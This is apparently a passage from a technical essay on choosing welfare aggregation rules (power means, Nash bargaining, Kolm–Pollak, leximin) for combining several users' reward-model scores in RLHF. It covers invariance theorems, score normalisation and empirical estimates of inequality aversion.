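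Adding 1 to the minority member's scores raises all three arithmetic means by 0.2, so the arithmetic mean still chooses A. The other two rules also choose A, because the minority member is now the best-off person under every response and the extra weight for worse-off people goes to the majority. Adding 1 to everyone's scores changes only the geometric mean's choice, from B to A, which now scores 1.70 against B's 1.67. The geometric mean depends on ratios, and the shift reduces the ratio of the majority's scores to the minority member's under A from 9 to 1.7.

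Changing the scores in a way that keeps them all in the same order, such as squaring every one, doesn't affect which option has the highest minimum, but it can affect which has the highest arithmetic mean. A developer who takes logarithms before averaging will choose B, because the mean of the logarithms ranks the options in the same order as the geometric mean of the original scores.

So the arithmetic mean needs a common unit but no zero, the minimum needs comparable levels, and the geometric mean needs a zero for each person but no common unit. A power mean at any other positive, finite α needs both a zero and a common unit. Papers tend to obscure these differences by using "scale invariance" for two different properties. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* lists it among the axioms behind the whole power-mean family, where it can only mean that multiplying everyone's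 scores by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged. *S2T-RLHF* (2026), a paper on crediting the separate parts of a response during RLHF, lists it among the properties of Nash's bargaining solution, where each player's scores can be multiplied by a different factor without changing the chosen outcome.

### What each kind of comparison permits

In 1970 Amartya Sen proposed a way to study these dependencies. If two sets of numbers carry the same information about how well off people are, a rule should rank the options the same way on both. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, compares this to measuring mass in kilograms or in grams. When the numbers carry less information, a rule has to give the same ranking under more changes of scale, so fewer rules qualify.

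If scores can't be compared between people, a rule's rankings must stay the same when each person's scale is shifted and stretched separately. The only rules that meet this condition and satisfy strong Pareto are serial dictatorships, in which one person's scores decide the ranking, a second person's scores break any ties, and so on.

If people's units are comparable but their zeros are not, the only possible rule is to rank options by the sum of their scores. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved this in 1977, assuming strong Pareto, anonymity, and that the ranking of two options depends only on the scores for those two. In the two-person case, suppose Ann and Bob score one response $(a, b)$ and another $(a+t, b-t)$, so the totals are equal. Subtracting $a$ from all of Ann's scores and $b-t$ from all of Bob's turns the pairs into $(0,t)$ and $(t,0)$, which are equally good by anonymity.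 Because the zeros aren't comparable, these shifts can't change the ranking, so the original pairs are equally good too. Only the total matters, and by strong Pareto a larger total is better.

The same two economists showed that if only levels are comparable, adding separability leaves leximin and its mirror image, leximax, which favours the best off.

The choice of rules widens a little when both levels and differences are comparable, because a rule's ranking then only has to stay the same under a common shift and a common stretch of the scores. Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality*, describes Kevin Roberts's 1980 result that such a rule must equal the average score plus a term that depends on how far each score lies from the average. The minimum has this form, and so does the Gini rule. But Deschamps and Gevers showed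 in 1978 that anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and a mild equity condition leave only the sum and leximin, which rules out every α strictly between 0 and infinity. To defend α = 1 or α = 2, a developer therefore has to claim to know where zero is, or at least deny that zero is arbitrary.

Once zero is fixed, the rule's rankings only have to stay the same when all scores are multiplied by the same positive number, and the Atkinson family now meets this requirement. Adler needed this requirement as the sixth axiom to narrow down the prioritarian rules. Under it, the rate at which a small gain to one person makes up for a small loss to another can depend only on the ratio of their scores. Only the power functions meet this condition, and Atkinson reached the same functions by requiring measured inequality to stay the same after a proportional rise in all incomes. Pigou–Dalton then requires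 α above 0.

### The product and bargaining

The geometric mean survives a separate stretch for each person without being a dictatorship, because it doesn't also have to survive a separate shift. In John Nash's 1950 theorem, the zero comes from the disagreement point, which is what each person gets if the bargaining fails. With utilities $u_i$ and disagreement utilities $d_i$, the solution is the agreement that maximises

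$$\prod_{i}(u_i-d_i)$$

among those that leave nobody below $d_i$. Nash showed that no other solution has four properties. It is efficient, treats people in symmetrical positions alike, survives a separate change of zero and unit for each person, and stays the same when someone deletes agreements that the parties were not going to choose. Economists call the last property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

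The proof for two people shows how each property is used. We shift both disagreement utilities to 0 and stretch each scale so that the agreement with the highest product sits at $(1,1)$. No agreement can then have a total above 2. If one did, a lottery that picks it with a small probability and $(1,1)$ otherwise would have a product above 1. So all agreements lie in the triangle where both utilities are at least 0 and their sum is at most 2. If the whole triangle were available, symmetry and efficiency would select $(1,1)$. Deleting the unavailable points leaves $(1,1)$ as the choice, and undoing the shifts and stretches gives back the original agreement.

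Nakamura (2025) notes in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* that economists have long criticised the deletion property. The paper uses a weaker version that also covers cases where the parties can't use lotteries. A developer choosing one of three fixed drafts faces such a case.

Nash's theorem identifies one agreement but does not rank the others. In 1979, Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura gave axioms for a full ranking by the product, with zero set at an outcome that is as bad as possible for everyone. Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, objected that a barely perceptible change for someone near zero could then outweigh enormous changes for others. For example, with five people, raising one from 0.001 to 0.02 increases the product even if the other four fall from 0.90 to 0.43. Someone at 0.001 may have a claim that strong if zero is the worst outcome imaginable, but the claim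 is hard to take seriously if zero is just the bottom of a rating scale.

### Bradley–Terry scores

Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. Each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, so the unknown constant in the scores can differ between prompts as well as between reward models. For the same three drafts, Ann's model might give scores from 3 to 5 while Bob's gives scores from −7 to −4, but we can't conclude from this that Ann is happier. Of the three rules, only the arithmetic mean ranks the drafts the same way regardless of how each person's scores are shifted.

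The arithmetic mean still needs a common unit, and the Bradley–Terry model supplies a kind of one. A gap of 1 is the difference at which a person chooses the better response 73% of the time. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Weighted Utilitarianism*, argue that real choices contain enough information to compare differences in utility between people, at least in principle. But treating equal consistency as equal importance requires a further assumption. Suppose Ann and Bob care equally about the difference between two drafts, but Ann reads carefully and picks her favourite 95% of the time, while Bob picks his 73% of the time. Ann's gap is 2.9 and Bob's is 1, so the mean gives her preference almost three times as much weight.

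Negative scores cause a separate problem. If two people each score one response −3 and another 2, the products are 9 and 4, so the worse response ranks higher. Nebel points out that other values of α fail differently. At α = 1/2, the formula takes the square root of a negative number. At α = 3, it favours making people below zero even worse off, and at α = 2/3, it favours transfers from the worse off to the better off among people below zero.

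Every prioritarian rule whose rankings stay the same when all scores are multiplied by the same positive number runs into this kind of trouble. Nebel's proof starts from four people at 0. For some loss $w$ between 0 and 1, raising one person to 1 and lowering another to $-w$ leaves things exactly as good as before. Doubling the amounts gives $(2,-2w,0,0)$, which by invariance is also as good as $(0,0,0,0)$. Splitting the gain equally between two people and the loss equally between the other two gives $(1,-w,1,-w)$, which is strictly better by Pigou–Dalton. But this distribution also results from making the original exchange once in each pair, so by separability it should be exactly as good as $(0,0,0,0)$. A developer with negative scores therefore has to move the zero, give up invariance to rescaling, or give up priority for the worse off.

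One way to remove the minus signs is to exponentiate. If $v_i=e^{r_i}$, every $v_i$ is positive, and shifting $r_i$ by a constant stretches $v_i$. The geometric mean of the $v_i$ survives separate stretches, just as the arithmetic mean of the $r_i$ survives separate shifts, and in fact they are the same rule:

$$\log\,(v_1v_2\cdots v_n)^{1/n}=\frac{r_1+r_2+\dots+r_n}{n}.$$

A developer who averages raw rewards could thus claim to be maximising Nash welfare, and the claim would be true of the exponentiated scores. Taking the arithmetic mean of the exponentiated scores instead favours unequal scores. Raw scores of 0 and 4 have a lower mean than two scores of 2.5, but their exponentials average 27.8, compared with 12.2 for the equal pair. The name of a rule is therefore informative only if the scale of the scores is also known.

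### The Kolm–Pollak rule

Nebel mentions another prioritarian family, which accepts positive and negative scores alike. It is named after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, and it adds up $-e^{-\lambda u_i}$ for some positive constant λ. Written as an equally distributed equivalent, it is

$$K_\lambda=-\frac1\lambda\log\left(\frac{e^{-\lambda u_1}+\dots+e^{-\lambda u_n}}{n}\right).$$

Montero and colleagues apply this soft minimum to standardised rewards, with $k$ in place of λ. As λ rises, it moves from the arithmetic mean towards the minimum.

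The weight on a person's score is proportional to $e^{-\lambda u_i}$, so the relative weights of two people depend on the difference between their scores, not their ratio. Adding 1 to every score adds 1 to $K_\lambda$ and changes no ranking. In the running example, A wins for λ below about 1.2, B wins from there to about 16, and C wins above that, wherever the common zero is set.

Kolm argued for measuring inequality by differences in pay. His example was the strikes in France in May 1968, which ended in an equal percentage rise for everyone. Labourers on 80 pounds a month got 10 pounds more and executives on 800 got 100 more, and the radicals felt cheated. The rise left Atkinson's index unchanged but widened the monthly gap between the two groups from 720 pounds to 810.

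The rule's ranking is unaffected by adding the same constant to everyone's scores, but Bradley–Terry scores can be shifted by a different arbitrary constant for each person. At λ = 2, adding one point to one person's scores divides that person's weight relative to the others by 7.4. Multiplying all the scores by a constant can also change the ranking. If the scores in the example ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the switch from A to B would come at λ = 0.012.

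### When the worst option sets the zero

Putting zero at the lowest score any available option gets removes negative scores, but Nebel shows how this can go wrong. In the example, Ann and Bob are equally badly off, and a planner can either benefit each of them by 1 unit or benefit Bob alone by 3. With zero at the worst level on offer, the options are $(1,1)$ and $(0,3)$. At α = 1/2, each person contributes twice the square root of their level, so $(1,1)$ wins with a total of 4 against 3.46.

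Then a third option appears that would make both of them 100 units worse off, and it becomes the new zero. The first two options become $(101,101)$ and $(100,103)$. The second now wins by 40.30 to 40.20, so adding an option that is worse for everyone has reversed the choice between the other two.

The same thing happens with drafts from a language model. If zero is each person's lowest score among A, B and C, the minority member gains nothing from A and the majority gains nothing from C, so B has the only positive product. If the model then produces a fourth draft so garbled that all five people score it −1, their gains become their original scores plus 1, and A wins, as in the last row of the earlier table. If the developer draws 16 candidates for each prompt and sets zero at each person's lowest score among them, one bad sample can change how much weight a minority gets. When zero is very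 low, everyone's gains are nearly equal in proportion, so the geometric mean, and every other finite α, ranks responses much as the arithmetic mean does.

### Real changes and changes of unit

The theorems above heavily restrict what a developer may do, and some philosophers and economists think one of these restrictions rests on a confusion. Doubling every score could mean that everyone is twice as well off, or that someone has halved the unit. Sen noticed in 1977 that his framework didn't distinguish these two cases.

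Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, illustrate the problem with two options: $x$, which gives two people welfare levels of $(40,70)$, and $y$, which gives them $(50,50)$. The rule chooses the larger sum unless someone falls below a minimum acceptable level, in which case it gives priority to the worst off. If the minimum is 30, nobody is below it, so $x$ wins. If everyone's welfare then really falls by half, to $(20,35)$ and $(25,25)$, $y$ wins. Halving the unit of measurement after that returns the numbers to $(40,70)$ and $(50,50)$, but nobody's life has changed again, so $y$ should still win. A rule that takes only numbers as its input has to choose $x$, because it can't distinguish this case from the first.

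They fix this by giving the rule the scale as well as the scores. The rule then has a separate ranking of score lists for each scale, and its ranking for one scale determines the others. Sakamoto gives an example with money. If a rule adds up $g(u)$ for incomes in dollars, and a dollar is worth 100 yen, the same rule adds up $g(0.01u)$ for incomes in yen. The rule gives the same answer in both currencies, however curved $g$ is.

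In a review of Adler's book, Nebel reaches a similar result by treating levels of welfare as quantities with a dimension, like 5 kilograms, instead of bare numbers. The λ in the Kolm–Pollak rule then has the dimension of one over welfare, so changing the unit of welfare changes the numbers for λ and $u$ but not their product. Nebel compares this to trees that double in height every year. Two trees that grow for one year and two years have a lower average height than two that each grow for a year and nine months, but multiplying all the growing times by 12 reverses the order. This doesn't make a year a natural unit of time. On Nebel's view, a rule whose ranking can change when everyone's welfare actually doubles doesn't require a natural unit of welfare either.

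Nebel objects that Morreau and Weymark give up on a single rule that covers every scale. In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel adds that they compare utilities to grades, whose meaning a marking rubric can fix, and that it is unclear what would fix the meaning of utilities for well-being. Nebel also admits a gap in his own earlier proposal, which assumed that amounts of well-being can be added and divided as lengths can. He now prefers to define rules directly on levels of welfare, without numbers.

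The Kolm–Pollak rule can rank responses differently when every score is multiplied by the same positive number, but this is no reason to reject it, provided that λ is stated with a unit. If a new version of the reward models produces scores twice as spread out for the same responses, the person training the model has to halve λ. The rule still needs comparisons between people, which this adjustment does not supply.

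### Normalising reward scores

Developers usually handle mismatched scales by normalising the scores before combining them. Each method amounts to an assumption about what is equal between people. In the table, $u$ is one person's score for a response, $\bar u$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of that person's scores, $u_0$ is their score for a baseline response, and $d$ is their score if there is no agreement.

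| Method | New score | What it treats as equal between people |
|---|---|---|
| Range scaling | $(u-u_{\min})/(u_{\max}-u_{\min})$ | The gain from the worst response to the best |
| Variance scaling | $(u-\bar u)/s$ | The average response, and a gain of one standard deviation |
| Win rate | $1/(1+e^{-(u-u_0)})$ | The same chance of preferring the response to the baseline |
| Disagreement point, with the product | $u-d$ | The same percentage increase in the gain over no agreement |

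Range scaling removes both the unknown constant and the unknown unit. Like the scaling in the heart-transplant study, it gives people equal influence however much they care. Economists who add up range-scaled utilities call the rule relative utilitarianism. In the five-person example, range scaling changes the response with the highest minimum score from C to B, because C is the majority's worst response and now scores 0 for them.

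The result also depends on which responses set the range. In *Well-Being Measurement*, Adler and Decancq (2021) defend the Same History Principle, under which two people with the same attributes and preferences are equally well off. This principle is a useful check on a normalisation. Suppose Ann and Bob have identical circumstances and tastes, but Ann's candidate responses run from 0.5 to 0.9 and Bob's run from 0.1 to 0.9. After range scaling, a response worth 0.7 to both scores 0.5 for Ann and 0.75 for Bob. Using the same large set of responses to fix everyone's range would prevent this difference.

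Variance scaling depends less on a single extreme response but shares the other weaknesses. If someone likes all the drafts about equally, $s$ is tiny, and dividing by it can turn noise into strong preferences. About half of the new scores are negative, so the developer can use the arithmetic mean or the Kolm–Pollak rule but not a power mean with α above 0. In the example, the majority's scores for A, B and C become 1.11, 0.20 and −1.31, and the minority member's become −1.37, 0.39 and 0.98. The arithmetic mean picks A and the Kolm–Pollak rule at λ = 1 picks B.

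A win rate is the predicted probability that a person would prefer the response to a fixed baseline, such as the answer the model gave before training. The unknown constant cancels out because it is in both scores. The result always lies between 0 and 1, so any α can be used, and 0.5 means the response is as good as the baseline. The drawback is that win rates compress large differences. A lead of 2 over the baseline gives a win rate of 0.88 and a lead of 4 gives 0.98, so the second two points of reward add much less than the first two. Someone who mildly but reliably prefers a response also gets the same win rate as someone who desperately needs it. Averaging win rates at α = 0 isn't neutral about inequality either. The curve is concave above the baseline, where the average favours whoever is worse off, and convex below it, where the average favours unequal scores. For example, leads of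 −4 and 0 have an average win rate of 0.26, against 0.12 for two leads of −2.

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) uses a related method to train small language models to bargain. In games about dividing goods, the researchers find a reference agreement for each role, using allocations that are efficient and leave neither side envying the other, and then pass the model's result through a curve that is steepest around this reference. For buying and selling, they measure how much of the available price range each side captured, and for scheduling meetings, they use the range of values across the times both sides can attend. The curve always rises, so it preserves each role's ranking of outcomes within a scenario. That is enough to train one negotiator, but not to average the rewards of two, because applying a curve to each one's rewards can change which outcome has the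 higher average.

With a disagreement point, the Nash product needs no common unit. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) proves this for a setting where people who fail to agree get the average of their utilities over all the options. Multiplying someone's utilities by $c$ multiplies that average by $c$, so their gain over it also scales by $c$ and the best allocation stays the same. This matters when people report their own scores, because a mechanism that uses the raw size of reports can be exploited. The same paper constructs a two-person case where this happens, and avoids the problem by scaling every report to the same length. In the running example, the minority member can get B instead of A under the arithmetic mean by multiplying all their scores by 5.

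For a Nash objective over several parties' learned rewards, a developer can set each party's zero at its lowest possible reward for the prompt. With $R_m$ as the reward model for party $m$, the policy then tries to increase

$$\prod_m\Bigl(R_m(x,y)-\min_{y'}R_m(x,y')\Bigr)$$

on average over prompts $x$. This cancels the constant for each prompt and each reward model, makes every factor at least 0, and survives a separate stretch for each party. It has a price in data, though. The developer has to estimate the reward of the worst responses accurately as well as that of the good ones, and people seldom compare terrible responses with each other. The arithmetic mean doesn't have this problem, since it needs no zero. For open-ended text, the worst possible response is also likely to be extremely bad, which pushes the product towards the arithmetic mean.

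The developer can instead set zero at the reward under a reference policy, usually the model before training. This is easier to estimate, but some responses will then give someone a negative gain, and the developer has to rule them out. If the reference response were C in the example, both A and B would leave the minority member worse off, so no change would be acceptable to everyone.

A reference policy also carries any existing unfairness into the comparison. Suppose the current model's answer is worth 0 to each majority member and −1 to the minority member. Relative to that answer, the minority member gains 1.1 from A and 1.4 from B, while each majority member gains 0.90 from A and 0.75 from B, and A has the higher product of gains. The current model treats the minority member so poorly that almost any answer counts as a large gain for them, which reduces their influence over the new model.

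## Finding a value for the parameter

Once the scale and zero are fixed, α determines how much one person may lose so that someone worse off can gain. Most people have views on such exchanges but not on α itself, so economists infer α from the exchanges that people and governments accept. They have done this mainly for incomes, and their estimates range from about 0.1 to above 3.

### The leaky bucket

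In 1975, the economist Arthur Okun proposed a thought experiment in which money is carried from a richer person to a poorer one in a leaky bucket. Suppose a dollar is taken from someone with an income of $5,000 to give to someone with an income of $1,000. How much of it can leak before the transfer stops being worthwhile?

Suppose a person with a high score $h$ loses a small amount $\delta$, and a share $s$ of it reaches a person with a low score $l$. Each person's weight is proportional to their score to the power −α, so the loss costs $h^{-\alpha}\delta$ and the gain is worth $l^{-\alpha}s\,\delta$. The transfer is worth making if

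$$s \;\ge\; \left(\frac{l}{h}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

When the higher score is five times the lower one, the share that has to arrive is 45% at α = 0.5, 20% at α = 1 and 4% at α = 2. The rule also works in reverse. If $s$ is the smallest share that someone will accept, then

$$\alpha=\frac{\log s}{\log (l/h)},$$

so a person who insists that 30% arrives across a 5 to 1 gap has an α of 0.75.

The required share is higher for large transfers, because the gap between the scores narrows as the transfer proceeds. With scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and α = 1, 11% of a tiny transfer has to arrive, compared with 17% of a transfer of 0.3.

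Replacing one response with another is also a leaky transfer. In the five-person example, moving from A to B takes 0.15 from each of four people, or 0.60 in total, and gives the fifth person 0.30, so half of the amount taken is lost. B is the better response when α is above about 0.53.

### Taxes, foreign aid and surveys

*Inequality Aversion for Climate Policy* (Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek) collects 435 estimates of α from 24 studies. Estimates based on a whole tax system or a country's whole income distribution are usually above 1, and most lie between 1 and 2. Those based on a transfer from one identifiable person, group or country to another are usually below 1. There is little support for values above 3.

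Some of the studies use leaky-bucket questions. Others look for the α that would make an existing tax system the best one available, given that high taxes discourage work. A third method assumes that governments set taxes so that every taxpayer gives up the same amount of utility. If utility is the logarithm of income, equal sacrifices are equal percentages of income, so a proportional tax implies α = 1 and a progressive tax implies a higher value. Tax codes partly reflect bargaining power, but the last two methods assume that governments tax people as they ought to, which Del Campo and colleagues call a "heroic assumption".

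Del Campo and colleagues calculated new estimates of α for foreign aid from reported losses, which average about 79% of the money. The estimates are between 0.52 and 0.74 for countries that funded education in Zambia while 89% to 94% of the money was lost. This assumes that the donors knew about the losses and considered them acceptable.

The reviewers suspect that people become less generous when they can see who will lose. People may also care less about foreigners than about compatriots, but one study asked about the distribution of income across the whole world, without naming donors, and its estimates were between 2 and 3. This suggests that seeing who will lose is the more important factor.

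Three studies use ethical principles to constrain α, but none gives an upper bound. One principle is that cutting a rich person's consumption by some percentage and raising a poor person's by the same percentage is an improvement. At α = 1, the two changes cancel out exactly if the percentage is tiny, so the principle requires α above 1 for tiny changes and above 2 for larger ones. Another principle, solidarity, holds that both rich and poor should end up better off when less is lost in transfers between them, and it requires α above 1.

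Surveys give much less consistent answers. Amiel, Creedy and Hurn (1999), in *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality*, put leaky-bucket questions to students in Australia and Israel and found median values of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, far below what economists usually assume. A welfare function based on the Gini coefficient fitted the answers better than one with a constant α. Seidl (2003), in *Measuring Inequality Attitudes by Defective Leaky Buckets*, objected that the design did not let students perceive inequality as either measure defines it, and that it forced them to answer as though they liked inequality. Camacho Cuena, Neugebauer and Seidl, in *Compensating justice beats leaky buckets*, add that taking money from the richest person lowers most measures of inequality even if all of it leaks, so the usual intuition that some of the money has to arrive to keep inequality from rising is wrong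 in general. A useful question therefore has to be about which outcome is better overall, not which is more equal.

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from *Leaky Bucket in the Real World* (Pirttilä and Uusitalo, 2007), which reports a questionnaire sent to a random sample of 3,000 people in Finland, of whom 45% replied. One question proposed taking €100 from people in the top tenth of incomes, with only part of it reaching people in the bottom tenth. Another offered a choice between two wage distributions, one more equal and the other with a 10% higher average. Both questions were built around the same α, so that a person with exactly that α would be indifferent each time, and this α varied between respondents.

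| α built into the questions | Amount arriving from €100 | Supported the transfer | Preferred the more equal wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | €50 | 30% | 72% |
| 1 | €25 | 29% | 66% |
| 2 | €6 | 23% | 61% |
| 3 | €1.50 | 24% | 58% |

The same people had a median α below 0.5 on the transfer question and above 3 on the wage question. Of those who opposed the transfer, 63% still preferred the more equal wages. Pirttilä and Uusitalo suggest that people may support fair wages but not payments to those who don't work, and that the loss is much easier to see in the transfer question. Support for the transfer fell by only six points as the leak grew from 50% to 98.5%. Many respondents were therefore probably giving their opinion of redistribution and paying little attention to the leak.

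### Health and life satisfaction

Surveys about health or life satisfaction come closer to what a developer needs. Cropper, Krupnick and Raich (2016), in *Preferences for Equality in Environmental Outcomes*, asked 913 Americans to choose between two clean-up programmes. One left two regions with cancer risks of 1 and 9, and the other gave both regions the same risk, which the researchers raised or lowered until the person switched. The median respondent would accept a risk of about 7.5 in both regions over the unequal programme, whose average risk was 5. This corresponds to an α of 2.8 in a formula adapted to harms. The same sample had a median α of 0.07 on leaky-bucket questions about income.

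The health figure depends heavily on the formula. It comes from averaging the risks $x$ after raising them to the power 1 + α. We could instead apply the ordinary power mean to each region's chance of staying free of cancer. If we read the risks as cases per thousand people, these chances are 99.9% and 99.1%, and the median answer corresponds to an α of about 440. The two chances are proportionally so close that the difference between them only matters when α is very large.

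About 29% of respondents always chose equal risks, even when both regions would have had a risk of 9. No finite α fits their answers, because choosing equal risks of 9 makes one region worse off and benefits nobody. The mean α among the other respondents was 0.72.

*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) asked people in Britain to act as policymakers. Participants rated five short descriptions of lives from 0 to 10, and the median ratings were 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. They then chose between a policy that gave everyone the same life and one that gave most people a better life and a few a worse one. Of those who could decide, 87% were averse to inequality, and their answers were not significantly related to their politics. In the American survey, by contrast, 88% of extremely liberal respondents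 would make an income transfer with no leak, compared with 16% of extremely conservative ones. Questions about income seem to reflect opinions about taxation that questions about well-being avoid.

A single α also fits the British results badly. At each point on the scale, the median participant accepted the unequal policy if one person in ten would lose two points, but not if one in five would. This implies that losing two points mattered about six times as much as gaining two. A power mean reproduces that ratio with α ≈ 3 for lives rated 2, 4 and 6, but needs α ≈ 7 for lives rated 6, 8 and 10. Even allowing for the uncertainty between one in ten and one in five, no single α fits both ends of the scale. The Kolm–Pollak rule, in which weights depend on differences between scores, fits every step with a single λ of about 0.9 per point.

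These medians are rough, and people tend to exaggerate small probabilities. Cooper and colleagues calculated that the median participant would consider Britain's actual distribution of life satisfaction, which has a mean of 7.45, as good as everyone having a life satisfaction of 5.69. That is 1.76 points below the mean, but a typical correction for exaggerated probabilities reduced the gap to at most 0.74 points.

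### Taking the value of money out of an income estimate

An α estimated from incomes mixes the falling value of money with priority for the worse off, but some algebra can separate the two. Suppose an income $y$ gives well-being $u=y^{1-\theta}$, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how fast the value of money falls. Someone who applies inequality aversion α to well-being gives an extra pound the value

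$$u^{-\alpha}\frac{du}{dy}\;\propto\; y^{-\alpha(1-\theta)}\,y^{-\theta}=y^{-[\theta+\alpha(1-\theta)]}.$$

The exponent in brackets is what an income study measures. If we call it η, then

$$\eta=\theta+\alpha(1-\theta),\qquad \alpha=\frac{\eta-\theta}{1-\theta}.$$

A utilitarian has α = 0, so η = θ. An income estimate of η = 0.5 is consistent with utilitarianism if θ, the rate at which money's marginal value falls, is also 0.5.

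One possible value for θ is 0.61, from Cropper and colleagues. They asked people to choose between a sure sum and a coin toss for $10 or $90, and the average answer implies this value if people are cautious about money only because each extra dollar is worth less to them. With a θ of 0.61, income estimates of 0.5, 1.5 and 2 become α values for well-being of −0.3, 2.3 and 3.6. The same survey's mean income estimate, 0.21, becomes about −1, which would mean that respondents wanted to give priority to people who were already better off. More likely, a bet worth less than $100 and a question about national incomes measure different curves.

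At η = 1 the formula gives α = 1 for every θ below 1, but this assumes that well-being is zero when income is zero. If well-being is instead the logarithm of income and reaches zero at some subsistence income $y_0$, then $\eta=1+\alpha/\log(y/y_0)$, and an η of 1 implies α = 0. Converting η to α therefore requires a zero point for well-being, which income data don't provide.

Even a correct α for well-being would produce different weights on another scale. At α = 1.5, someone with a win rate of 0.4 gets 1.8 times the weight of someone at 0.6. On a scale where the two scores are 0.01 and 0.9, the ratio of weights is more than 850. The published figures can be used to choose a range worth trying, perhaps 0 to 3, but not a value within it.

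### Small exchanges and large ones

A developer could ask people about simple exchanges between two users and work out α from the answers. But reasonable answers about small exchanges can commit the developer to absurd ones about large exchanges. Nebel and Stefánsson (2021) prove this for prioritarian rules in *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution*, adapting the economist Matthew Rabin's result about small and large gambles.

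Suppose Ann and Bob are both at some level of well-being, and we would refuse to raise Ann by 1 unit if it lowered Bob by half a unit. Suppose too that we would refuse at every level. Let $f$ be the concave function that a prioritarian adds up, and let $D$ be the value of the half unit just below 100:

$$D=f(100)-f(99.5).$$

Refusing at level 100 means that the unit from 100 to 101 is worth less than $D$. Refusing at 101 means that the next unit is worth less than the half unit from 100.5 to 101, which is at most half of the unit from 100 to 101. So each unit is worth less than half of the one before, and all the units above 100 put together are worth less than

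$$D+\tfrac12D+\tfrac14D+\dots=2D.$$

Going from 100 to 99 is a loss of at least $2D$, because the lower half unit is worth at least as much as the upper one. So we would have to refuse to lower Bob by 1 unit even if Ann could gain a million.

Milder judgements lead to the same kind of result. If at every level we refuse to accept a loss of 0.9 in exchange for a gain of 1, we must also refuse a loss of 8 in exchange for any gain, however large. The same is true for groups, so we would rather leave everyone where they are than lower half of a population by 8, however much the other half gained.

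In the power-mean family, priority can't fade at high levels, because the rankings stay the same when all scores are multiplied by the same number. Nebel and Stefánsson show that if we refuse, at even one level, a 0.5% loss for Bob in return for a 1% gain for Ann, we also have to refuse a 2% loss for Bob in return for any gain for Ann, however large.

Calculations for particular values of α show what makes the choice difficult. The table gives them for two people who start with the same score.

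| α | Loss to one that just cancels a 1% gain to the other | Loss that no gain to the other can outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.995% | None |
| 1 | 0.990% | A fall to 0 |
| 2 | 0.980% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.971% | 29% |
| 10 | 0.909% | 7% |
| 96 | 0.501% | 0.7% |

Refusing the 0.5% loss therefore requires an α above 96. At the values economists normally discuss, inequality between people with almost equal scores barely affects the power mean. If judges compare responses whose scores differ only slightly between users and show any clear preference for equality, the fitted α will be huge, and the power mean will behave like the minimum in training.

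Nebel and Stefánsson consider three responses to these dilemmas and find all of them unpalatable. We could look for a different kind of rule, but rank-weighted rules such as the Gini have a similar problem. In a population of 10,000, preferring equality in a 0.9 for 1 exchange between every two neighbours in the ranking means refusing to lower half the population by 2 units even if the other half gains more than $10^{229}$ units. We could accept the extreme results, but then we would have little reason left to reject leximin. Or we could decide that our dislike of small inequalities is a mistake, which moves us towards using the sum. Nebel and Stefánsson hope that someone will find a better rule, but they think the dilemmas give some support to utilitarianism.

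Falling marginal utility doesn't explain the small judgements either. Suppose a utilitarian would refuse, at every wealth level up to $100,000, to take $500 from one person to give another $1,000, solely because of the falling marginal utility of money. If the two people have $75,000 each, the utilitarian must also refuse to take $8,000 from one to give the other $17 trillion.

A ceiling on reward scores reduces the problem, since nobody can gain without limit. But at α = 2, if two people each score 0.2, raising one to 1 still doesn't justify lowering the other to 0.11. A developer who accepts α = 2 should be willing to defend refusing that trade, as well as being nearly indifferent to a 1% difference.

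### Aversion that changes with the level of welfare

Hospitals normally give priority to the worst off by treating the sickest patients first, but in a disaster many switch to saving as many lives as possible. In *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) propose a family of rules that similarly become more utilitarian as total welfare falls.

A simple welfare threshold for switching between the average and the minimum would not work. Suppose a hospital maximizes the average chance of survival in a crisis, when welfare is below 0.4, and the minimum in normal times, when welfare is above 0.4. It has one ventilator, which can raise a weak patient's chance of survival from 0.2 to 0.3 or a strong patient's from 0.6 to 0.9. If the hospital declares a crisis, it treats the strong patient, and the average is 0.55, which is too high for a crisis. If it declares normal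 times, it treats the weak patient, and the minimum is 0.3, which is low enough to be a crisis.

Echenique and colleagues avoid this by requiring consistency: the welfare level that determines the rule has to equal the level that the rule produces. In their simplest version, for scores between 0 and 1, welfare $v$ is a mixture of the average $\bar u$ and the minimum $u_{\min}$, and the weight on the minimum is $v$ itself:

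$$v=(1-v)\,\bar u+v\,u_{\min}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad v=\frac{\bar u}{1+\bar u-u_{\min}}.$$

In the five-person example, this gives 0.45 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.50 for C, so B wins. Dividing everyone's scores by ten gives 0.070, 0.066 and 0.050, so A wins. No power mean can change its ranking when the scores are rescaled, because the ratios between them stay the same. The Kolm–Pollak rule has a similar tendency without any self-reference.

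They also characterise the opposite rule, which gives the worst off more priority as welfare falls. The evidence doesn't settle which direction is right. Fitting the British life-satisfaction answers requires a higher α at higher levels, as in the triage rule. But Pirttilä and Uusitalo cite an experiment in which people disliked inequality at low incomes and were neutral about it at high ones.

The medical argument depends on scarcity, but giving one user a good answer rarely prevents a chatbot from giving another user one. A developer who adopts either rule also has to defend the absolute level of the scores, which is hard if a score of 0.5 means only that a response is as good as the old model's.

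### Learning α from choices

Instead of choosing α directly, a developer can estimate it from choices between lists of scores. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, give a method for this. If $\mathbf u$ and $\mathbf v$ are two lists and $W_\alpha$ is the power mean, they model the probability that the decision maker prefers $\mathbf u$ as

$$P(\mathbf u\succ\mathbf v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau[\log W_\alpha(\mathbf u)-\log W_\alpha(\mathbf v)]}}.$$

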